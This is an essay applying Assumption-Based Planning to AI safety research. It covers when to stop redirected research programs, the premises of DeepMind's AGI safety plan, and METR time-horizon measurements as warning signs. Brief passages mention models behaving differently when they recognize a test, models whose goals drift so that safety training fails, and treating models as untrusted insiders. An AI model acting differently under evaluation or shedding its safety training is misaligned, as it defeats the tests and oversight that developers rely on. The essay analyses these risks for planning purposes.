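Suppose the AI safety group describes its plan as "make advanced models honest". Dewar and colleagues use a similar statement, an army's promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers, as an example of one that reveals little. No army would aim for low-quality soldiers, so the promise implies almost nothing about the world. It would reveal more if the army were choosing between a few excellent soldiers and many mediocre ones. In the same way, "make advanced models honest" would become a choice if the group said it would accept a model that refuses one question in ten in return for fewer false answers.

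Applying the negation test to the goal as it stands reveals very little. The group presumably assumes that people will build advanced models and that some would otherwise be dishonest. If either premise were false, the group might have to close, but so might every other group working on honesty, so these premises don't help it decide what to do next. Negating something more specific, such as continued access to the inside of models, changes nothing because the group has not yet said how it will pursue its goal.

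Now suppose the group commits half its team, five people, to studying models' internal activity for two years. The group can then apply the same test to much more.

| Premise | What the group would do if it were false | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|
| The group will be able to see inside the most advanced models | Move the five researchers to methods that use only a model's answers | Yes |
| Lying leaves a recognizable trace in a model's internal activity | Drop the technique | Yes |
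| A detector built for today's models will work on those released in two years | Look for a method that is quick to rebuild for each new model | Yes |
| Other groups will keep working on honesty | Carry on as before | No |

The last premise matters to the field but doesn't affect what the five researchers do, so it resembles the Army's assumption that it would fight alongside other nations.

The group did not have to settle what honesty is before making this list. If it decides after a year that the word covers two properties, it will still need access for any project that looks inside models, but it will have to rewrite the premise about traces, perhaps once for each property. Dewar and colleagues expected an organization's list to grow from one planning cycle to the next, because an important assumption usually stays important until events make it obsolete. A research group should expect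 to delete entries as well as add them.

ABP may be less useful for some entries in the table than for others. Iley and Bil point out in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions* that the method targets assumptions about what the future holds, not assumptions about how people hope the plan will perform. The premise about access clearly concerns the future, but the premise about traces is closer to a hope about performance, since the five researchers are there to find out whether it is true. The distinction can be hard to draw because some premises involve both. The Army's premise about its long-range weapons, for example, concerned performance but depended heavily on what rivals did.

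The group can check the premise about traces with an early experiment, as Fischbach and Steinhardt recommend. ABP is probably more useful for matters outside the group's control, such as access. Researchers can also easily overlook these matters, if Rice and colleagues are right that technical staff concentrate on technical assumptions.

A group that finds a load-bearing, vulnerable assumption doesn't have to abandon the project. ABP's designers built it for the military, which tries hard to avoid strategic risks, and they thought this might limit its use in business, where firms often take risks for a large return. Research also needs risky bets. The group might reasonably go ahead even if it thought access had only a 65 percent chance of continuing, but it would know that the project depended on that access.

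### Using ABP after planning and during it

ABP is a "post-planning" tool partly because plans create assumptions of their own. Dewar's *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of a company that rebuilds its manufacturing in a novel way because a competitor is about to make the same product at lower cost. The company now depends on the new equipment arriving as planned, and perhaps on interest rates staying stable for three years. Neither assumption was in its original analysis of the threat, because both came from the response it chose. Similarly, a research group that commits to a technique may come to depend entirely on the one engineer who can run the software.

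A finished plan also makes it easier for outsiders to help. It is hard to get people with different backgrounds together for long enough to write a plan, but they can review its assumptions afterward. Dewar suggests telling them that the list has every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. A newcomer may then notice that a seemingly obvious one is missing, and Dewar reports that people have found some of the most critical implicit assumptions this way.

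Assumptions can be found before planning is finished. Dewar notes that even organizations that plan continuously usually freeze their plans long enough to get management's approval. Research groups have similar pauses when they apply for a grant, hire someone or buy computing time.

ABP offers much less to a group that does not yet have a plan. Dewar (2002), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, writes that ABP is not useful for planning from scratch because it leaves out the world in which no assumption fails, which planners may consider the most likely. He says he kept the method's role narrow to avoid overselling it and to emphasize where it was most useful. But he also thought ABP could help during planning, and that people could pay attention to assumptions without formally applying the method, a practice he called Assumption-Based Thinking. A group still choosing a topic could do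 this in an ordinary meeting by asking what each proposed project assumes. If it wants a formal procedure at that stage, the Learning Plan is a better fit.

The critics' worry about rigidity is justified if a funder demands a full ABP exercise from a group at this stage. The group would have to commit to a technique to have something to analyze, perhaps months before it had a good reason to choose one. Its plan could then be fixed too early even if its goal stayed open.

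### Choosing a research document to examine

A research agenda that lists every open problem in a field, even in ranked order, is much like the first version of the Army Modernization Memorandum. A mission statement is even less useful. The method needs a document that assigns people, money or computing time and so rules out something the group would have liked to do. A two-year staffing plan and a grant proposal with a realistic budget both do this.

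A proposal can mislead, though, because applicants write it to persuade a funder, so it is worth comparing with what people in the group are working on. Dewar and colleagues accept current operations as a starting point but prefer a plan, because operations are often a mix of old plans and improvised changes. They also advise listening to what people say at meetings.

The best time to examine such a document is after the group has made its choices but before it has hired anyone or signed contracts, while it can still change course easily. The group does not need to follow all five steps. Dewar and colleagues thought listing important assumptions was useful by itself because it helps an organization understand what it is doing. A group that has only an agenda could start by deciding which projects it would drop if it lost half its budget.

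## Can a program that changes its goals be shown to have failed?

When a project in open-ended research fails, the group can often give it a new goal and carry on, which makes it hard to follow through on a decision to drop it. Much of the benefit of finding doubtful assumptions early comes from stopping early, so a group that never stops may gain little from looking for them.

MacMillan and colleagues' example of a technology with a 5 percent chance of working shows how much depends on stopping. The firm could expect to gain 165 because it would spend the final 200 only if the technology worked. Suppose instead that after a failure there is a chance s that the firm spends the 200 anyway, on some new use that comes to nothing. Its expected gain is then

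165 − 0.95 × 200 × s = 165 − 190s

If the firm carries on half the time, the gain falls to 70. If it always carries on, it loses 25, the same as if it had committed the whole budget at the start.

### Why staged funding depends on stopping

In finance, an option is a right to buy something later at a price fixed today. Management researchers apply this idea to factories and research projects, which they call real options when a small first investment gives a firm the choice of making a larger one. Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), argue that paying in stages limits a firm's losses only if the firm abandons bad projects partway. A firm that pays all ten installments on a bad project loses as much as one that pays at once.

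The holder of a financial option can easily tell whether it has failed, because the option has a market price that the holder cannot affect and it expires on a known date. A firm developing a new technology has no market price to consult, affects the technology's value through its own work, and usually has no fixed end date.

A successful trial proves that a project can succeed, but a failed one does not prove that it can't. Adner and Levinthal compare this with Karl Popper's view of science, in which a test can refute a theory but never prove it. A failed trial shows only that these people, with this much time and money, missed a milestone, or that one group of customers did not want the product. Another year or a different market might have changed the result.

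The team also finds new directions as it works, and these become its reasons for continuing the project even though they played no part in the case for starting it. A team with more freedom to redirect its work can find more of these reasons.

People must then negotiate when to end the project, and their interests differ. An executive with 20 projects can lose one without much trouble, but the manager of that project may see more promise in it, know less about the alternatives, and have a career at stake. Adner and Levinthal call this the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers at one high-technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally decided to end but which kept getting reprieves.

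A project can also outlive its usefulness without anyone making an obvious mistake. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" when a firm has costs it cannot recover. Suppose a project will be worth 120 and is expected to cost 100. After spending 90, the team learns that it needs another 50. Nobody would have approved a total of 140, but the 90 is already spent, so spending 50 to get 120 makes sense. The same thing can happen again at the next milestone.

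Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to give project teams strict deadlines, milestones and a narrow choice of markets. They concede that a firm with such rigid criteria will waste discoveries made by projects that failed at their original aim. A strict reviewer might have discarded Yanai and Lercher's worm data, for example. Adner and Levinthal therefore think real options suit an overseas factory or a license better than a new technology with many possible uses.

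Their article is a conceptual argument supported by a few anecdotes. It predicts that firms using real options properly will abandon projects earlier and more often than others, but offers no data on whether they do.

### Whether early criteria preserve early ignorance

Rita McGrath, who helped develop discovery-driven planning, disagreed in a published response written with Ferrier and Mendelow, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004). They argue that criteria written at the start reflect what people knew then, and the project is supposed to change what they know. A surprising result may mean that the assumptions behind the criteria were wrong, in which case the team would be stopping for a bad reason.

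For example, an AI safety group might agree in advance to end its lie detector project if the detector catches fewer than 80 percent of a model's lies. The detector catches 60 percent, but the group discovers that a third of the "lies" in its test were honest mistakes. The result meets this abandonment criterion but no longer means what the group expected it to mean.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate their view with a ship exploring an uncharted river for gold. The captain changes course repeatedly as new landmarks appear. The gold turns out to be closer to the coast than anyone expected, so the company builds a railroad to it instead of relying on boats. The story shows why nobody could have written the whole plan in advance, but the example is convenient because the river leads to gold. If there were none, the captain would also keep finding reasons to explore further.

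They also argue that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can delay a project, expand or shrink it, or design it to serve more than one purpose. A power plant that can burn several fuels may be worth its extra cost even if the owner never thinks of closing it. These choices can make a project more valuable, and shrinking it reduces losses, but a project that will never work keeps losing money until someone ends it.

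McGrath and colleagues accept that firms have trouble ending projects, and see this as a management problem that firms can reduce by working in stages and reassessing regularly. In 2001 McGrath advised a team that planned to spend heavily on services for Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology, because it assumed millions of devices would have it within three years. The team switched to small markets where customers would pay to have an existing problem solved. The company later moved the work into an existing business unit and closed the separate venture.

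This is a useful example of a firm stopping a project while keeping what it had learned. But McGrath became involved because this team was making little progress, so the case is weaker evidence that teams free to explore will stop on their own.

In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply that their critics overlooked the difference between investing to gain access to a known set of next steps and experimenting in a way that reveals new ones. They also deny that stopping is simply a matter of implementation, because a firm that becomes efficient at abandoning projects has to give something up.

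The tradeoff seems real. Regular reviews may help a firm notice a bad project, but whenever a discovery gives a team good reason to relax its criteria, it also gives the team a reason to continue. McGrath and colleagues are right that early criteria can be badly wrong. How much freedom a team should have to change its goals therefore depends on how often pursuing the new goals turns out better than starting a different project.

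### How new targets prolong a hopeless program

A small model shows both the benefit and the drawback of redirection. Suppose a program works in rounds, each of which succeeds with probability p, and ends when a round succeeds. After a failed round, the group finds a new target with probability r and begins another round. Otherwise it gives up.

The program continues after a round with probability (1 − p)r. If N is the expected number of rounds, then

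N = 1 + (1 − p)r × N

which gives

N = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)r)

The chance that the program eventually succeeds is pN.

| Chance of success per round | Expected rounds if r = 0.5 | Eventual success if r = 0.5 | Expected rounds if r = 0.95 | Eventual success if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0% | 20.0 | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 10% | 10.3 | 51% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 33% | 4.2 | 83% |

A program that cannot succeed lasts two rounds on average if the group finds a new target after half of its failed rounds, and 20 rounds if it finds one after 95 percent of them. The same increase raises the overall chance of success from 33 to 83 percent for a program with a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each round. So a funder who avoids groups that are good at finding new targets will waste less money on hopeless programs but lose many of the successes.

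Suppose a funder supports equal numbers of hopeless programs and programs with a 20 percent chance of success per round, without knowing which are which. If r is 0.5, the hopeless programs use about 55 percent of all rounds. If r is 0.95, they use about 83 percent, because the good programs succeed and leave while the hopeless ones keep finding new targets.

The funder can't prove that any program is hopeless but can learn a good deal from repeated failure. A program that was equally likely to be either kind has a 75 percent chance of being hopeless after five failures, and a 90 percent chance after ten. After k failures, the general formula is

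1 / (1 + 0.8ᵏ)

Being unable to prove that a program has failed is less serious than it sounds, because a funder deciding where to put the next million dollars needs to compare the odds and can do that without proof.

The calculation assumes that each failure is evidence about the next target. A group will often argue that its new target is so different that the old failures do not count. The group may be right, depending on whether the targets share a premise. If five failed lie detectors all relied on a trace of lying inside the model, their failures are much weaker evidence against a sixth that uses only the model's answers.

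The model also keeps p constant, although groups often learn from failure. If each failed round makes the next more likely to succeed, a funder should be more patient. A group that expects such improvement should be able to name something it can do now that it could not do a round earlier.

### Kuhn, Lakatos and Feyerabend on when to give up

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about theories. In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists' firm commitment to the theories they learned as students is useful because it guides which problems they work on and what results they expect, so they notice when something does not fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Kuhn thought that in ordinary periods a failed prediction casts doubt on the scientists' ingenuity, not on the theory.

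This is a reason not to question every premise all the time. A group that gave up its main idea after one bad result would seldom find out what the idea could do. But Kuhn was describing established sciences, whose theories had already solved important problems, and a new program has no such record to justify keeping its main idea after bad results.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when patience is justified by judging research programs over time instead of single theories. In Lakatos (1978), *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, each program has a "hard core" of claims that its members agree not to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they can change. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation formed one such core. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and looked for another cause, such as an unseen planet.

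In ABP's terms, the hard core consists of load-bearing assumptions that a group has decided to protect. The group can still write them down, so that colleagues know which premises it will not question when it fails. A written list also helps settle whether old failures count against a new target. A group that changes its target but keeps its hard core is continuing the same program, so its earlier record should still count.

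For Lakatos, a program is progressive as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet. A program is degenerating if it only explains facts after others have found them, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought this had happened to Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would occur in an advanced industrial country, and then had to explain why it happened in Russia.

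Research groups that change their goals can more easily use a related test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos did not object when a program solved a different problem from the one it started with, if the new problem was more interesting and important. He objected when people ended up working only on problems they had created themselves. His example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and, in Lakatos's unsympathetic account, ended up writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn.

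Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected that without a time limit these standards were "verbal ornaments" with no practical force. A program that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, and if its members can wait as long as they like, the standards never require them to stop.

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a program with advising people what to do. He held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating program even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as they do not deny its poor record. He wrote that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk", and he wanted the scores of competing programs to be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

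However, he thought journals should refuse most papers from degenerating programs and research foundations should refuse to fund the programs. He admitted that these decisions would need common sense and could be controversial, and he wanted people to be able to appeal them.

This brings back Feyerabend's problem. If foundations follow the advice, they will end some programs that would have recovered, but if they ignore it, the standard again forbids nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no developed answer and that the problem is still open.

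One example of the danger comes from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in intelligence-test scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported very large differences in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these differences, and the environmental program moved ahead. A foundation that had followed Urbach's judgment would have stopped funding that program.

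One recovery shows that funders should expect to make mistakes, not that they should support every program indefinitely. How many mistakes they should tolerate depends on how often apparently degenerating programs recover. Lakatos's answer is more useful to a scientist who can work cheaply in private than to a foundation that must choose among proposals. A foundation needs some rule for ending support, even if the rule will sometimes be wrong.

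### Deadlines, outside reviewers and a record of changes

A program with a limit on time or money can be ended without proof that it failed. The limit works best if it applies to the whole program. If each target has its own two-year deadline, a group can get another two years by changing the target.

The redirection model gives some idea of what is lost when programs can change their goals. The table compares programs that have no chance of success with programs that have a 20 percent chance per round, where both kinds find a new target 95 percent of the time.

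| Limit on the whole program | Average rounds, hopeless programs | Average rounds, promising programs | Promising programs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 4.2 | 83% |
| 10 rounds | 8.0 | 3.9 | 78% |
| 5 rounds | 4.5 | 3.1 | 62% |
| 3 rounds | 2.9 | 2.3 | 47% |

A limit of ten rounds removes 60 percent of the work on hopeless programs and prevents few successes. The same limit would do much more harm to ambitious programs with a 5 percent chance of success per round, reducing their success rate from 51 to 33 percent. This partly supports McGrath and colleagues' objection to judging projects by the calendar, since a deadline that suits one kind of research may be far too short for another.

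A group that reaches its limit can still apply for more money in competition with new proposals, but it must show why its latest goal is better than theirs. This also reduces the waste that Adner and Levinthal worried about, because a funder can end the original program and still support the discovery. Adner and Levinthal suggest that narrow mandates suit teams better than whole firms, which can hardly promise in advance to ignore what they learn. The record of ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, in stopping projects early offers some evidence on how this works.

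Organizations can also set aside a fixed sum for what management researchers call slack search, meaning small, loosely controlled explorations that nobody has to justify individually. The size of the fund limits the total loss, and senior managers examine an idea only when it needs a large sum. This would suit March's playful researcher. McGrath and colleagues object that slack search gives no way to tell sensible persistence from wasteful escalation. That matters less while the sums are small, but someone has to judge the idea when it needs more money than the fund can provide.

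Outside reviewers can help because they have less to lose from stopping. McGrath and colleagues cite Montealegre and Keil's study of the troubled baggage-handling system at Denver International Airport, which identified four steps in ending a failing project: recognizing the problem, re-examining the course of action, looking for alternatives and carrying out an exit. They also list conditions that help, including having different people start and evaluate a project, stating spending limits publicly and making failure less threatening. The Denver case is modest evidence for research, because everyone knew what the baggage system was supposed to do. Reviewers of an open-ended program also have to decide whether its new goal is worth pursuing, and the people who know most about that usually work in the program.

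Reviewers may also misread the reason for a failure. Adner and Levinthal returned to this problem in *Strategy Experiments in Nonexperimental Settings* (2024). When a result depends on a team's effort and insight, a failed prototype may mean that the idea was bad or the team did not work on it well enough. Their example of persistence is Thomas Edison, who kept believing through a long series of failures that a suitable filament for the light bulb existed. Edison ran his own laboratory and did not have to persuade anyone to let him continue, but a panel that visited halfway through would have had little but failures to judge.

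Reviewers can do better if they can see how the program's goals have changed. ARIA, a British research funding agency, changed course during one of its AI safety programs, and any group that does this can record the old goal, the new one and the reason for the change. Suppose a group studying whether AI models report their reasoning honestly keeps this record:

| Month | New goal | Reason for the change |
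|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measure whether models report their reasoning honestly | – |
| 12 | Measure whether models admit to using a hint | Experiments showed that "honesty" covered two separate properties |
| 20 | Get human graders to agree on what counts as an admission | The graders disagreed too often for the results to be usable |
| 28 | Build better software for comparing graders | Existing software could not handle the group's grading scheme |

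The change at month 12 came from a finding about models, and the new goal is clearer than the old one. By month 28, the group is working on a problem created by its own grading scheme. Lakatos thought Carnap had done much the same. Each change looks sensible on its own, and the software may be necessary, but a reviewer who reads the full record has good reason to ask when the group will measure a model again.

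The record also lets people say that a program failed at one goal without deciding whether it failed overall. If the software becomes popular, the group will have produced something useful, but it still won't have measured honesty. Without the earlier entries, the group could claim that it had meant to build the software all along.

Recording each change of goal won't stop a group from making more, since a clever group can write a good reason for every change. The record is more useful if the group also writes down, before each round, what result would make it abandon the current goal, much as Rice and colleagues' Learning Plan requires for each test. The group can revise this criterion between rounds, but not after seeing the result it was meant to judge. Allowing these revisions meets much of McGrath and colleagues' objection to relying on judgments made early, when little is known. A group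 could still keep revising for any number of rounds, so the limit on the whole program has to stay in place when the goal changes.

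## Can warning signs be watched for AI systems that do not exist yet?

ABP requires signposts to be unambiguous (people who see one agree on what it means) and genuine (nobody has staged it). RAND's team found such signposts easier to define for technology than for politics.

Political signposts are sometimes available, though. Dewar and colleagues retell how Shell's planners wanted warning that the Soviet Union might open up to the West, so they listed politicians who might lead such a change and economists who might advise them. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was a usable signpost because the planners had worked out who would have to act.

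Signposts for AI may be harder to choose than the Army's signposts for technology. The Army was watching for countermeasures to weapons that already existed, but people planning for much more capable AI have to decide what to watch before they know how it will work.

### Five premises in Google DeepMind's safety plan

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind sets out a research plan for preventing AI from doing severe harm and openly states the plan's premises. It defines severe harm as harm that significantly damages humanity. The plan concerns systems that perform at least as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

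Such planning faces what they call an evidence dilemma. Waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harm means waiting too long, but precautions based on little evidence may be useless or even harmful. They propose to work now on the risks they can foresee and postpone work on the rest until they know more. Postponing that work is safe only if the evidence arrives in time, so the plan relies on what ABP calls signposts.

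Shah and colleagues assume that companies will keep building the most advanced AI in the current way, by applying more and more computing power and data to systems that learn and search. Their plan therefore concentrates on safety methods that developers could add to today's training at short notice. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and they cite an analysis that found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. If progress stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but so will the danger it addresses, and they expect the plan to fail "relatively gracefully". If a different kind of AI replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate, and they will have to rethink the whole approach.

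Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will keep improving after it matches the best people. People could not reliably judge the work of a system better than that unaided, so the plan has AI systems help to supervise one another. Part of the evidence for the assumption comes from games. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, and the highest human rating ever was 2882, a gap that gives the program an expected score of about 99 percent. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why AI would stop at the human level and found none. If it does stop there, the company will have prepared more supervision than it needs, which is one of the less serious mistakes it could make.

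They assume that nobody knows when these systems will arrive and that 2030 is plausible, so they leave out foundational research that might make AI safer but could take many years. The evidence is mostly that forecasts disagree and keep changing. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061, and in a 2023 survey the date was 2047. In a review of 95 older predictions, those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If the systems turn out to be decades away, the foundational research would have had time to succeed.

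Another premise is that AI may speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research again. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a growth model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and c a fixed stock of computers, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

θ is a constant, λ measures how much additional research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The growth rate keeps rising if λ/β is greater than 1, because each improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next, and falls if the ratio is below 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so values above 1 remain possible. In other areas of software, the typical estimate was above 1 but too imprecise to be conclusive. The model also ignores researchers'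 need for computing power to run experiments, so it overestimates growth. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers may have very little time to react, so safety research will have to use AI to keep up. If growth does not accelerate this way, developers will have more time.

The company's approach depends most on the premise of approximate continuity, which holds that AI's general abilities will not jump far when computing power, data and research effort rise gradually. This premise allows the company to test its methods on each generation of models and to postpone work on risks that current trends do not point to. Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology. AI researchers have predicted average scores on broad sets of tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Single skills are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found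 only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90 percent in one step. They think they would very likely have missed some major problem if AI jumped in a single step from today's chatbots to systems that could replace all human work.

### What would show that a premise was failing

The reasons that Shah and colleagues give for each premise suggest what to watch.

| Premise | Possible signpost of failure | How much warning it gives |
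|---|---|---|
| Current methods continue | Money and leading researchers move to another approach, or abilities stop rising as computing power grows | Probably a good deal |
| No ceiling at the human level | AI stays level with the best people in many fields despite far more computing power | Little needed, since failure makes the problem easier |
| Timing is uncertain and 2030 is plausible | Forecasts based on different methods converge on a date | Depends on the date |
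| AI may speed up AI research | Gains shrink as AI does more of the research | Little needed, for the same reason |
| No large, general jumps | A new model does far better than predicted on many kinds of task | Almost none |

The signpost for a change of method resembles Shell's list of names. Shah and colleagues argue that the current approach will keep its lead because companies have invested heavily in equipment for it and many people have trained in it. Outsiders can roughly track both the investment and the number of people trained. A rival approach would probably have to attract money and people before it could produce the most capable systems.

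The premises about timing and acceleration are only claims that something is plausible, so it is hard to imagine an event that would refute them soon. Five slow years would not show that acceleration was impossible. A sign that acceleration has begun is more useful to planners, and such a sign may already exist. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the findings, gives a central estimate that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase was probably due to AI's contribution to the research.

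This is good evidence that the premise belonged in the plan, but it is a poor signpost for anyone outside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Dewar and colleagues advised planners to work out who is best placed to monitor each signpost and whether the monitoring is feasible. Here an outside group could do the monitoring, but readers have to trust its judgment about evidence they cannot see.

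Continuity is the hardest premise to monitor because the clearest sign that it is false would be a large jump in capability, and by then the damage might be done. Under ABP, an organization should act now on an assumption that may fail without warning, unless it could respond quickly afterward. For DeepMind, that would mean some safeguards that do not depend on foreseeing what the next model can do, such as limiting what any model can access on the company's computers. The plan includes a second line of defense like this, which treats a model as an untrusted insider.

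The other signposts also depend on continuity, because a trend gives warning only if the next step roughly follows it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a change of method could break continuity too. ABP's advice to imagine one failed assumption at a time would miss the combination of a change of method and a break in continuity, which probably most deserves an exception to that advice.

Even if the premise is true, it implies less warning than it seems to. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to computing power and research effort, not calendar time. Suppose a warning sign appears when developers are one tenfold increase in computing power away from a dangerous ability. If computing power grows fourfold a year, they have about 20 months before they reach it. If acceleration doubles the pace, to sixteenfold a year, they have about 10 months.

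Smooth progress can also look sudden in the tasks that matter. A model that succeeds at each step of a plan 90 percent of the time completes all 20 steps of a 20-step plan 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99 percent per step, that rises to 82 percent. Someone who measured single steps would have expected the jump, but Shah and colleagues point out that researchers often find the smoother measure only afterward, when they know what to look for.

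Shah and colleagues name something to watch for one of the risks they postpone. A model that learned a great deal while working on a task might change its goals as its understanding changed, and its earlier safety training might then no longer hold. They think current models learn far too little in this way to pose this risk, and they want developers to keep monitoring the ability. To turn this into a signpost in ABP's sense, the company would have to choose a level of ability at which it stops postponing the risk, and that requires a trustworthy measurement of what models can do.

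### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement of this kind is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

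P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model succeeds at 80 percent of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks.

A horizon of eight hours does not mean a model can work alone for eight hours or do a professional's daily job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The times humans took on the tasks are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

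The measure's great advantage as a signpost is that it follows a trend. The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A later account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months.

The difference matters for ABP's advice on when to act. Suppose a company needs a new safeguard, which takes a year to build, before models can do a month of human work (about 160 hours). If the horizon is 20 hours today, models reach 160 after three doublings. That takes 21 months at seven months per doubling, so the company could wait nine months before starting. At four months per doubling, it takes a year, so the company has to start at once.

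### How benchmarks wear out

Unlike a new enemy weapon, which is still a meaningful signpost after the first sighting, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) gradually loses its meaning as models improve. Once the best models can do nearly all the tasks, their scores no longer show which is better or by how much.

METR's original tasks approached this point in early 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. But few very long tasks were left for the model to fail, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even with a doubling every four months, that interval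 covers more than 14 months of progress. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of whether AI can fix real software problems, had also lost its value, but for different reasons. Nobody could tell what a given score meant, because models had seen some of the problems during training, which raised scores, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions, which lowered them.

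Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that its trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from one another. If the horizon doubles every four months, that factor equals almost five months of progress. An error of that size would be tolerable for someone planning years ahead, but a company waiting for models to cross a fixed threshold could easily act too late.

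Equal steps on the scale are not equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so claims about how fast AI is improving have no firm basis. A threshold signpost can still work, since it only needs to show that a model has passed a certain point, but someone still has to establish what models at that point can do.

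It is also hard to ensure that a signpost is genuine. Dewar and colleagues were thinking of deliberate deception, such as false messages from an enemy, but a developer can distort a benchmark without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 were, and that the topics were public. A company that trained its models on similar problems for ordinary commercial reasons could have raised its score. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which can make safety results falsely reassuring.

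The biggest gap in measurement is in research judgment, the ability most important to the premise about acceleration. Computers cannot easily score judgment about what is worth doing. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, but the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

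Results from inside companies also differ from those on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read a horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. It offers less reassurance about the pace of progress, because a measure can be far too high and still show correctly that abilities are rising fast.

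ABP's designers expected most assumptions to need several signposts, including some that planners start watching only after another has appeared. AI developers could use both ideas. For example, a rising time horizon could trigger a more expensive study of how much research AI does inside a company. Planners could also agree in advance to replace each benchmark before the best models complete, say, 80 percent of its tasks.

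### Whether present models can teach people about future ones

Measurements show what current models can do. Planning for future systems also requires some reason to think that findings from current models will still be true of them. Adam Shimi's 2021 essay "On Solving Problems Before They Appear" compares alignment research to trying to cure a disease that has not appeared yet, when nobody can collect data on it or give a patient a trial drug.

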